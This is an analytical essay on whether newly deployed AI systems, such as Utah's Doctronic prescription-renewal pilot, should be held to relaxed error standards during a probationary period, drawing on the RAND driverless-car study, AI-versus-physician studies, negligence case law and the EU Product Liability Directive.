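# Should deployed AI systems get probationary periods with relaxed error standards?

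## What a probationary period would relax, and what it would restrict

A probationary period for an AI system is a limited time in which the system serves real users under special terms before full approval. Utah has been running one since January 2026 for Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, then review a monthly sample.

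People propose probationary periods because a system may get better with use, and because its performance with real patients can't be known before it is used with them. The dispute is over whether the system should be allowed more mistakes during this period than a finished one would be. An error standard sets the rate and severity of errors above which a system may not operate or its operator faces a penalty. "Relaxed standards" can refer to at least three separate concessions, and a regulator can grant any one without the others.

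A tax office that wants a chatbot on its helpline could relax any of three things. It could relax the entry requirement by letting the chatbot start without the exam that human advisers must pass. It could relax the error limit by accepting wrong answers in 8% of calls for six months, instead of the usual 3%. Or it could relax the penalty by keeping the 3% limit but agreeing not to fine the supplier for breaching it until the six months are up.

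Utah openly relaxed the entry requirement. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*), but Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce its own licensing rules against Doctronic's renewals. It did so through a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends or softens specific rules for a limited, monitored trial. Waiving an entry requirement removes a source of evidence about a system's accuracy without changing the accuracy itself, so whoever grants the waiver needs to get that evidence another way.

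Utah's officials say they have not accepted a higher error rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes the safeguards as an attempt to replicate the standard of care, the level of care below which a person is liable in negligence for the harm they cause. That may well be the intention, but it is hard to check, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI's decisions but sets no maximum rate of disagreement.

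Penalties were only partly relaxed. Patients who are harmed can still sue, but the licensing division waived discipline for physicians whose only role in a renewal was to be named as the prescriber. Discipline and compensation both give professionals a reason to be careful, but compensation also shifts the cost of an error away from the injured person. A probation that waived compensation would therefore leave injured early users to bear the cost of errors made during the trial.

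A regulator can also tighten two things while it relaxes others. One is exposure, meaning how many people, cases and kinds of task a system's errors can reach. Doctronic may renew about 190 medicines but may not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances, and it received only 2,317 requests from January to September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The other is supervision, which is human review of the system's decisions before or after they take effect. A physician who reviews a renewal beforehand can stop a bad one, while one who reviews it a week later can phone the patient, which helps if the harm builds up slowly but not if the first pill caused it.

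### Relaxed compared with what?

Suppose an AI gets 4% of prescription renewals wrong and a regulator lets it operate anyway. Whether the regulator has relaxed anything depends on the comparator, the thing against which it measures the system's errors. There are four usual candidates (the rates below are invented):

- An average human. If the ordinary clinician gets 5% of renewals wrong, the AI is already better and the regulator has conceded nothing.
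- A competent human. If a clinician who takes proper care gets 3% wrong, the regulator is accepting one extra error in every hundred renewals.
- The service people now get. If one patient in ten runs out of pills while waiting for an appointment, and those lapses count as failures, a 4% error rate could be a large improvement even on a very good doctor whom nobody can get to see.
- A mature system. If a rival AI with years of use behind it gets 1% wrong, then 4% means four times as many errors as patients need to put up with.

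The fourth comparator may not exist when the first product of its kind arrives. Once it does, the case for relaxing error standards for new products weakens, because patients have a better alternative.

The choice of comparator has already shaped one decision, on whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the AI with the services people now get. Pharmacists in most states can already extend a prescription for a non-controlled medicine in some circumstances, based on the dispensing history. Doctors on telehealth platforms renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and in ordinary practices a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. The office reasoned that requiring the full record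 would hold the AI to a standard that several of these channels don't meet. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it.

In the same memorandum, the office acknowledges the comparison's weak points. An emergency doctor without the patient's records can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Old test results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The office also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed, which is a reason to count the harm of having no renewal at all. But the figure covers every cause of missed medication and doesn't show how many of those people a quicker refill would have helped.

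Critics of the pilot use a different standard. Perrone reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors, who train and take tests for years before they get a licence. So the two sides could agree on how accurate Doctronic is and still disagree about whether Utah has relaxed its standards.

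The agreement uses physicians' decisions as the benchmark, but the rate at which the AI matches physicians isn't an error rate. If the physician is wrong and the AI is right, the case counts against the AI, and if both make the same mistake, the mistake isn't counted.

### How a deployed system improves

Most AI systems do not learn on the job as a new employee does, although that is the hope behind most probations. What a model does depends largely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually fix the weights before release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and note that most providers of large language models release a new model every few months. Between releases, the model stays the same. As Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) put it in *Learning on the Job*, an agent that works out a difficult request today starts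 from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow.

An error by a frozen model can therefore lead to improvement only if somebody notices it and records the right answer, and the developer then uses that record to build, test and ship a new version. This gives supervision a second use, because reviewers who catch mistakes also supply the corrections the developer needs. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic promises something similar, with clinical outcomes feeding back into the AI's training.

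A few systems do update more or less continuously. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit. Its maker trains it on live user feedback and releases new versions throughout the day, in cycles of one and a half to two hours. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers with riders using an algorithm that updates itself from the outcomes of its own matches. In both cases the feedback arrives quickly and a single bad decision does little harm, since a programmer ignores a suggestion or a rider waits longer for a car. It is much harder to learn from wrongly renewing a heart medicine, because the harm may take months to appear and may then look like the disease.

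Tablan and colleagues take a route between the two. They leave the model's weights alone and attach an external memory, a type of product made by the company they work for. After each task, the agent writes a short rule based on the feedback, and it can look the rule up when a similar task comes along. This raised the agent's success rate on simulated customer-service tasks at a bank.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific version of a model, so any kind of update leaves the regulator with a certification that is in doubt. An updated system may improve, but part of its record then describes a version that no longer exists. Freezing the system keeps its record accurate but prevents improvement. Australia's government addresses a version of this concern in *Statement 35*, which requires public agencies to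 understand how automatic updates and online learning would affect a system in use, and how to switch them off.

### Ways of limiting the damage

Developers and regulators have three common methods for finding a system's errors before those errors do much harm, and can use the methods in sequence.

In shadow mode, the system runs on real cases, but its decisions don't take effect. A hospital might feed live patient data to an AI and store its recommendations while treating everyone exactly as before. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) describes this as a "silent trial" and recommends it for collecting evidence of how a tool performs where staff will use it. Strictly speaking, a silent trial comes before probation, since the system isn't yet serving anybody. Because it can reveal an error rate at almost no risk to patients, it's hard to defend exposing people to errors it would have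 caught. However, it can't show how doctors and patients behave once they start to rely on the system.

A phased rollout puts the system to work for a few people first. *Statement 35* gives two ways of doing this: splitting traffic between the new and old versions, or starting with a subset of users. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) contrasts this with a "big bang" launch, in which the whole organisation gets the tool at once.

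In sampling review, people check a fraction of the system's decisions after the fact. In the last stage of the Utah agreement, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Sampling is useful for estimating the error rate and noticing when it gets worse, but it misses most individual errors. If the AI makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 renewals, reviewers who check a random tenth of the renewals will find about ten, even if they spot every mistake in their sample.

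GitHub's *Safe Rollout* puts similar methods in stages for AI that works on software. The AI first only writes reports, then proposes changes for preview, then goes through a shadow evaluation if the team needs one, and only then changes the live system directly.

### Counting the errors that get through

A rough formula ties these pieces together:

uncaught harm = cases × error rate × share of errors not caught × severity

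Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases during probation and gets 5% wrong, and human reviewers catch 90% of its errors. It makes 50 errors, and 5 go uncaught. After probation, the improved system handles 100,000 cases without supervision and gets only 1% wrong. It makes 1,000 errors, and all of them go uncaught. That is 200 times as many uncaught errors as during probation, even though the error rate is one-fifth of what it was. For the two stages to do equal harm, severity (the average harm done by one uncaught error) would have to be 200 times as high during probation.

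On these numbers, the error rate matters least of the three things that changed. Exposure rose 100-fold and the share of errors that went uncaught rose tenfold, which far outweighs the fivefold gain in accuracy.

However, a small unsupervised trial can look harmless in total and still be bad for the people in it. Without reviewers during the probation, all 50 errors get through, which is still far fewer than 1,000. But each early user then runs a 5% risk of an uncaught error, compared with 1% for later users. With reviewers, the early user's risk is 0.5%, lower than it will be after the probation ends.

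The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If 45 of the 50 errors are trivial and 5 are dangerous, reviewers could reach a 90% catch rate by catching every trivial error and missing every dangerous one, so it is safer to do the calculation separately for each kind. The result also needs to be compared with the existing service. If that service would have made 2,000 equally serious errors in those 100,000 cases, 1,000 is an improvement.

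There are three main positions on what a probationary period should change. Some would tolerate a higher error rate at first, arguing that real use improves the system and that later users will gain more than early users lose. Others would apply the same standard from the first day, arguing that an injury is just as serious when a new system causes it. A third group would keep the standard fixed but limit the system's use and supervise it closely until its record justifies giving it more to do.

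## The case for tolerating more errors at first

Keeping an unfinished AI system out of service protects people from its mistakes but leaves them with whatever help they had before, which for some was a good doctor or a responsive tax adviser and for others a long waiting list or nobody at all. Those who would accept a higher error rate at first argue that the harm people suffer while waiting, which rarely makes the news, should count as much as the harm an early system causes. Utah officials made a version of this access argument for the Doctronic pilot. Dominic King, a vice president for health at Microsoft AI, told the news site TechCrunch that the biggest problem in healthcare is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft Says Its AI Surpasses Doctors' Diagnosis in Complex Cases* (Sizov, 2026).

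Supporters of probationary periods also argue that testing can't find every error. In a clinic, for example, patients describe their symptoms in ways no test-writer thought of, and staff skip steps when the queue is long, so a system that did well in the laboratory may make mistakes nobody has seen before. If those mistakes only appear in real use, delaying the release also delays finding them.

On this view, tolerating more errors at first lets an AI system start work earlier and improve faster. Whether these benefits outweigh the extra errors can partly be calculated, and the best-known attempt to do so concerns driverless cars.

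### The driverless-car calculation

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND published *The Enemy of Good*, a study of when to allow driverless cars onto American roads. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They projected road deaths in 500 scenarios, varying things like how fast the cars improve, how fast people buy them, whether people drive more as a result, and whether ordinary cars get safer too.

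RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets two of these scenarios side by side:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against the average human driver | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | by 2035 | by 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
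| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing the cars late leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers adopt them faster when they are nearly perfect from the start. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the study's finding that the 10% policy saves more lives under nearly all conditions in the short term and under all of them in the long term.

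When self-driving cars are released early, the first ones account for very few of the lives saved. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that are 10% safer than human drivers cover 5% of all miles, they save roughly 185 lives a year. If cars that are 90% safer cover half of all miles, they save more than 16,000. Early release saves lives mainly because a large fleet is already on the road by the time the cars are very safe.

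Early deployment also does better in Kalra and Groves's scenarios because they expect the cars to learn from driving. The cars are nearly perfect by 2035 in the early scenario but not until 2040 in the late one, because developers' small test fleets cover few miles. If the cars improved just as fast in testing, a regulator who insisted on near-perfection could admit them in 2035, and the gap between the policies would shrink.

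Even the worst cars that Kalra and Groves compared crash less often than the average driver, so their study supports releasing a system before it is nearly perfect, but not while it is worse than the people it replaces. Kalra described the choice as letting the cars out when they drive like teenagers or waiting until they drive like professionals, but teenagers crash more often than the average driver.

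A self-driving car that is 10% safer than the average driver could reduce total deaths and still increase the risk to some of its buyers. The average includes drunk, speeding and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober person might be safer driving themselves.

The 2020 release never happened, so the totals illustrate how the trade-off works rather than forecast results. Robotaxis have since built up real safety records. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company working on driverless vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

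### Starting below the human level

A similar sum shows what it would take to justify a system that starts out worse than people. Two quantities matter:

extra early errors = trial cases × (early error rate − existing error rate)

errors avoided later = cases brought forward × (existing error rate − mature error rate)

Suppose a hypothetical benefits office gets 5% of its decisions wrong. It lets an AI with an 8% error rate decide 10,000 cases, which produces 300 more errors than the office would have made. The developer learns enough from those cases to release a version with a 2% error rate six months sooner, and that version decides 50,000 cases in those six months. Compared with the office's 5% rate, this avoids 1,500 errors, five times as many as the trial added.

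If the trial brings the better version forward by only one month, it affects about 8,300 cases and avoids 250 errors, fewer than the 300 it added. So the argument for starting below the human level depends heavily on how much deployment speeds up the system's improvement. A promise that the system will improve isn't enough, since it might have improved anyway.

### Harms that only use can reveal

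In a model by Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, early release is worthwhile even if the AI never learns anything, because the regulator learns about its harms. Gans (2025) presented the model in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, responding to proposals to delay AI until people understand its harms. He showed that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about those harms.

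An invented example, much simpler than his model, shows why. A regulator is considering a tutoring program for schools. If the program is harmless, it does 10 units of good a year. If it stops children from learning to write, it does 20 units of net damage. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that it is harmful, so the expected result of the first year is a loss:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

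Now suppose that a year of use would show whether the program is harmful, and that the regulator could then withdraw it if it is. The program has a 60% chance of staying in use, so each later year is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The regulator should accept the expected loss of 2 in the first year, because the expected gain in the second year is larger.

But if waiting a year would settle the question just as well, perhaps through laboratory research, the regulator should wait, since it would avoid the loss and still get the 6 a year afterwards. The program and its risks are the same in both cases, and the only difference is how the regulator learns the answer.

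Gans thinks many of AI's harms can only be discovered through use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. Waiting produces no information about such harms, so in Gans's model, faster adoption is generally better, both to get the benefits earlier and to find the harms while there is time to react.

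The regulator has to be able to respond to harm, though. If schools have dismissed their writing teachers by the time the harm shows up, withdrawing the program won't restore the teaching they had. In the example, a regulator that couldn't withdraw the program would face an expected loss of 2 every year and should never approve it.

The example also leaves open how many schools should take part. If 1% of schools are enough to settle the question, a trial in those schools produces the same information for an expected loss of 0.02 instead of 2. Gans argues for a similar approach in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while the damage can still be limited. Common errors don't take many cases to find. An error that occurs in one case in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000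 cases. For an error that occurs in one case in 100,000, the same chance requires about 300,000 cases. That is a strong argument for wide release if the error is mild, but the same argument is alarming if the error is fatal.

Other economists are more cautious. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and found that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. They also found that companies don't adopt at the best rate when they don't bear all the damage they cause. A probation that relaxes penalties would leave companies bearing even less of that damage.

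Gans's model is about when to adopt AI, and allowing earlier adoption is different from allowing more errors. A regulator could accept the whole model, approve an early trial, and still set a maximum error rate above which the trial would end.

### Systems that already beat the human comparator

An AI system that makes fewer errors than the people now doing the job doesn't need a relaxed standard, at least if it is judged against those people. A regulator that rejected it for being imperfect would be holding it to a higher standard than the people it would replace or assist. People make this argument most often about medicine, where AI has done very well in recent tests.

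Microsoft announced one of the strongest results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. Medical AI typically processes all of a patient's symptoms, lab results and scans at once, but Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has to work step by step, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. It coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, selects questions about the patient's history and relevant physical findings, orders tests, and revises its diagnosis as the results come in.

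EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Those are big gaps, and the emergency cases suggest they aren't limited to unusual diseases. But Microsoft compared its system with generalists working alone, and difficult cases usually go to specialists or teams. The patients were also simulated, so the study couldn't measure whether treatment made anyone better.

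Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to the doctors who check the AI's work. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better than a physician at a task, they expect it to do better alone than with a physician correcting it, so requiring physician oversight would make care worse.

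Their main evidence on oversight is a 2024 meta-analysis that Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes. It covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved on the people's own results when the people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

A doctor's review could make an AI's diagnoses less accurate. Suppose the AI gets 95 diagnoses out of 100 right. The doctor reviews them all, corrects three of the five errors, and overrules eight correct diagnoses, leaving 90 correct. As the AI improves, the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses to overrule by mistake.

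If Emanuel and colleagues are right, a probation that relies on doctors to approve each decision could increase the errors it is meant to prevent. Doctors could still review a sample of decisions afterward, because they can't make a decision worse once it has taken effect. Nobody can know that the AI is better than doctors at a given task, though, until someone has compared them on it.

Most of the comparisons so far are artificial. In one that the piece cites, physicians judged Google's medical AI, AMIE, more effective than other physicians in 159 simulated consultations. In another, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 written cases, against 15.9% for 20 physicians who worked on a subset of 302. At least one comparison involved real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their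 best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for those whose doctors adjusted it. But insulin dosing is a narrow task with a numerical target, so the result doesn't carry over easily to diagnosing a new patient's chest pain.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad called the piece "foundationally weak, even as an opinion piece". The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that its central claim "remains unproven" because the studies didn't involve real-world medicine, according to Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Whyte may be right about what patients want, but that doesn't settle whether doctors or language models make fewer mistakes. Two of the four authors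 also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

The most useful objection comes from Sumant Ranji, a physician. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system that advised clinicians improved their documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. The trial tested an assistant, so it isn't direct evidence about AI working alone, but it shows that a system can do better on the things researchers usually measure without making patients healthier.

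Emanuel accepts that AI needs testing in real clinics, and told Southwick that uncertainty over regulation, liability and payment is holding back those tests. He also said that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose their patients. If he is right, a regulator can't check the claim that AI already makes fewer errors than doctors.

### What the early errors buy

Developers learn more from some early errors than from others. Suppose an AI confuses milligrams with micrograms in certain prescriptions. The first time somebody notices, the developer learns about a serious fault. If the system keeps running while the developer works on a fix, the developer learns very little more from the next 40 patients affected. A regulator could preserve most of the learning and prevent most of the harm by suspending that type of prescription as soon as the first case is noticed.

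Someone who favours early tolerance could reply that repeated errors are informative too, because they show how common a fault is and which patients it affects. It takes something like a thousand cases to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% one, so a trial that stopped at every mistake might never produce a reliable figure. That justifies letting a trial run long enough to get one, but not continuing if the figure turns out to be bad.

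The improvement might also come from something other than use. Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from several companies, and Sizov reports that much of the gain came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Swapping in a better model improved the diagnoses without exposing any patients to the worse diagnoses. Where progress comes this way, waiting a few months may do little harm, and there is less support for the RAND figures' assumption that the product gets better because people use it.

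Shadow mode can also replace some of the early errors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) covers a study in which researchers gave an OpenAI model the profiles and histories of emergency patients. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. The researchers learned this from the records, without letting the model treat anyone. Microsoft plans a similar test with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently.

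Shadow mode works less well when the system's actions change what happens next. A driverless car in shadow mode can record that it would have braked, but not whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. Once the car and the human driver first disagree, everything the car would have done afterwards is guesswork. A silent trial could not have produced the Kenyan result either, because advice can affect treatment outcomes only if clinicians see it. So people who favour early release are right that some lessons require it. But they still have to show that those lessons require a higher error rate, since developers could learn most of them from a system that already meets the normal standard.

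The best candidates for a higher error rate are probably systems that can't become accurate any other way. One example would be a telephone service that gives farming advice in a language with very few recordings. Its speech recognition would be poor until people used it, because there are no old calls to train it on. Callers would notice straight away when it misheard them, and the alternative is no service. Mishearing a fifth of callers in the first month would be annoying but hardly a scandal. The same error rate would be indefensible in a service that advised on insulin doses, however much the developer might learn.

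The last worry is that a single early disaster could set the whole technology back. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

RAND's two scenarios allow a rough estimate of how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to save more lives. Suppose a backlash would come before the early cars had saved anyone and would keep driverless cars off the road until 2070, while a late release carries no such risk. Early release then saves 1.1 million lives without a backlash and none with one, so on average it saves more than the 580,000 from late release unless the chance of a backlash is above 47%. A shorter ban would have to be more likely than that for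 waiting to save more lives, and one that ended by 2040 might lead to no more deaths than waiting would have.

That margin is comfortable, but it applies to cars that were safer than the average driver from the day they went on sale. A system that starts below the human level offers less benefit to offset the risk and is more likely to cause the disaster. After a fatal crash, its maker couldn't point out that human drivers would have killed more people, and would have to explain to the victim's family that the next version will be better.

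## The case for one standard from the first day

A dangerous dose harms a patient just as much when the system that prescribed it is new. Supporters of one standard from the first day therefore want a new system's errors to count in full. They don't ask for perfection, because experienced doctors and drivers make mistakes too. Courts faced much the same question about people long before AI, and they made no allowance for learner drivers' inexperience.

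### Learner drivers

In *Nettleship v Weston*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1971, a man agreed to teach a friend's wife to drive after checking that her insurance would cover him. During a lesson she lost control and hit a lamp post, and he broke a kneecap. She argued that he had known she was a beginner and couldn't expect her to drive like an experienced motorist.

The court held that a learner owes everyone, including the instructor, the care of a competent driver. It also held that Nettleship had not accepted the risk by getting into the car. Lord Denning said that only an agreement to give up any claim would count as accepting the risk, and Nettleship had asked about insurance, which showed that he meant to keep his claim. According to the later case of *Hinkson v Holder*, he recovered half his damages because he shared responsibility for the crash.

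Denning acknowledged the role of insurance. Every driver had to be insured, and an insurer could bear the loss more easily than an injured person, but the insurer paid only if the driver was legally liable. He thought the learner was morally blameless but should still be legally liable.

Lord Justice Salmon agreed that Nettleship should win but disagreed about the standard. He reasoned that an instructor knows a beginner will probably drive badly, so the beginner doesn't owe the instructor an experienced driver's skill. In his view, the claim succeeded only because of the conversation about insurance.

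Australia followed a rule close to Salmon's for 22 years, until its High Court ended it in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). A 16-year-old without a learner's permit had steered round a piece of tyre on a gravel road and rolled the car, leaving the man supervising him tetraplegic. Under the old rule, the boy owed his supervisor only the care expected of an inexperienced driver. Four judges in the lower courts tried to work out how much of the crash was due to inexperience and how much to ordinary carelessness, and reached four different results.

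The High Court of Australia also found the old rule inconsistent. Other road users can see a learner's L-plates, yet nobody disputed that the learner owes them the normal standard of care, so the supervisor's knowledge that the driver was a learner couldn't justify a lower one. Chief Justice Gleeson put less weight on insurance than Denning had. He thought the damage cars can do explains both why drivers have to be insured and why the law expects so much of them.

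Courts expect less care from children than from adults. But King (2006) points out in *Standard of Care for Residents and Other Medical School Graduates in Training* that American courts often hold children to the adult standard when they do something adult and dangerous, such as driving.

### Junior doctors

English judges have been slightly more lenient with beginners in hospitals, as one might expect, since nobody can become a doctor without treating patients.

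In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that a hospital doctor must show the skill appropriate to the post, however new the doctor is to it. The case concerned Martin Wilsher, who was born prematurely in 1978. A junior doctor put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings misleading, and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. He was left nearly blind. UK Human Rights Blog's *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (2017) compares this standard with the rule for learner drivers.

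However, a junior doctor can often meet the standard by asking for help. The junior doctor who misplaced Wilsher's catheter had asked a more senior doctor to check it, and the senior doctor missed the mistake. The court found only the senior doctor negligent. One judge, Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, would have judged juniors by their actual experience, leaving the patient to sue the hospital if it had put someone too inexperienced in the job.

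In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), the House of Lords later overturned the award because nobody had properly established that the excess oxygen caused the blindness, but it left the standard of care unchanged. A 2017 appeal applied that standard to a doctor who had seen a sick 13-month-old at the same hospital. Levy explains in *Wilsher revisited* that the 2017 case treats taking a history and examining the patient as core skills, and a junior doctor gets no allowance for lacking them.

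American courts disagree with one another about residents, the doctors who are training in hospitals after medical school. King found courts applying at least three standards to residents who already hold a licence:

- The general practitioner's standard. In one case, a resident 18 months into cardiology training misread the heart tracing of a man with chest pain, who died shortly after getting home. The hospital's chief of cardiology testified that many residents would have missed the abnormality. An appeal court said this was the wrong comparison and held the resident to the standard of a general physician.
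- The standard of other trainees at the same stage. An Ohio court used this for a trainee in infectious diseases whose patient died of a form of tuberculosis, and the jury found no negligence.
- The specialist's standard. A first-year resident in Connecticut, who had never performed this kind of neck fusion, was in effect the surgeon for one that left the patient partly paralysed. The court appears to have judged him as an orthopaedic specialist.

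States are still split, according to the American College of Surgeons, with some holding surgical residents to a sliding scale and others to the specialist's standard. King would allow residents the lower standard only if they told patients about their training and experience. A licensed resident would still have to be at least as good as a general practitioner.

Even lenient courts expect beginners to know their limits. In 2005 Wisconsin's supreme court judged an unlicensed first-year resident against other unlicensed first-year residents. He had treated a pregnant woman whose son died before birth. The court still upheld a finding of negligence, partly because he hadn't called a more senior doctor as her condition became dangerous.

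### What carries over to AI

In the English cases, the standard of care depends on the job, whatever the experience of the person doing it. By that reasoning, an AI that renews prescriptions would have to meet the standard of a competent clinician doing the same task from its first week. A regulator who preferred a lower standard for new systems would face the problem that divided the Australian judges, because someone would have to decide how many mistakes are reasonable for an AI that has been in use for three months.

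The Wilsher ruling suggests that a new system could meet the standard by passing difficult cases to a person, but only if it recognises which cases are difficult. King discusses a hypothetical resident who reads a heart tracing as well as anyone at that stage of training could, but misses a subtle sign and sends home a patient who then dies. The resident didn't ask for help because the tracing looked straightforward. A rule telling an AI to ask when unsure would fail in the same way when the AI is confident but wrong.

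AI companies also need leniency less than human learners do. Nobody becomes a good driver without driving on real roads, and society needs new drivers every year, whereas a company picks its own release date and can first run its system in shadow mode. Blaming a beginner who did her best may also seem harsh, but a chatbot has no feelings to hurt, and its maker pays any damages. One difference does favour leniency, which is that fixing a fault can improve every copy of an AI system, while each new driver has to learn to brake from scratch.

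*Nettleship* supports a single standard only for liability, though. The law lets learners drive even though they crash more often than experienced drivers, but it makes them or their insurers pay for the crashes they cause by driving below the normal standard. The same approach to AI would rule out relaxed compensation rules, but a regulator could still admit a system that made more errors than a mature one. A single limit on errors would need a further argument.

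### Software as a product

Liability for negligence depends on how carefully someone behaved, which is a problem for AI because a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still release a system that hurts people. Product liability usually depends on whether the product was unsafe. If an unsafe kettle burns someone, the manufacturer pays, however carefully it ran the factory.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this approach to software, including AI that people use over the internet and AI that companies give away as part of their business. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and a warning can't make a defective product safe, so a company can't avoid liability by listing everything that might go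 wrong.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Its original wording was "after 9 December", and the old directive continued only for products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December". National parliaments also have to write the rules into their own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a review from around the summer of 2026, found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

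Liability for updates is important for a system that is supposed to improve during probation. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The European Union removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that designs a system able to learn unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If an update or continuous learning changes a system substantially, European Union lawmakers treat it as newly released on the day of the change, which would probably bring some older AI products under the new rules.

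However, a better version doesn't prove that the earlier one was defective. This protects developers who improve their products and means a new system doesn't automatically have to match the best mature one.

The nearest thing to an allowance for novelty is a defence for risks that nobody could have known about. A company isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so what the company's own engineers knew is irrelevant. An AI company would struggle to use the defence for a fault that an ordinary silent trial would have exposed, and would presumably struggle more once the first injured users had reported the problem. Countries may also remove the defence, in some cases only for particular kinds of product. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the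 EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists the defence among the points on which national drafts already differ.

Neither a contract nor a national law can exclude or limit this liability towards an injured person. So a government could relax other rules during a probationary period, but it couldn't ask early users to give up compensation for the injuries that the directive covers.

However, many AI errors fall outside it. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. People who lose money because of a tax chatbot's wrong answer, or who suffer unlawful discrimination by an AI, would need another legal route. Victims also have to prove the defect and its link to the harm, although courts can lower the burden when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

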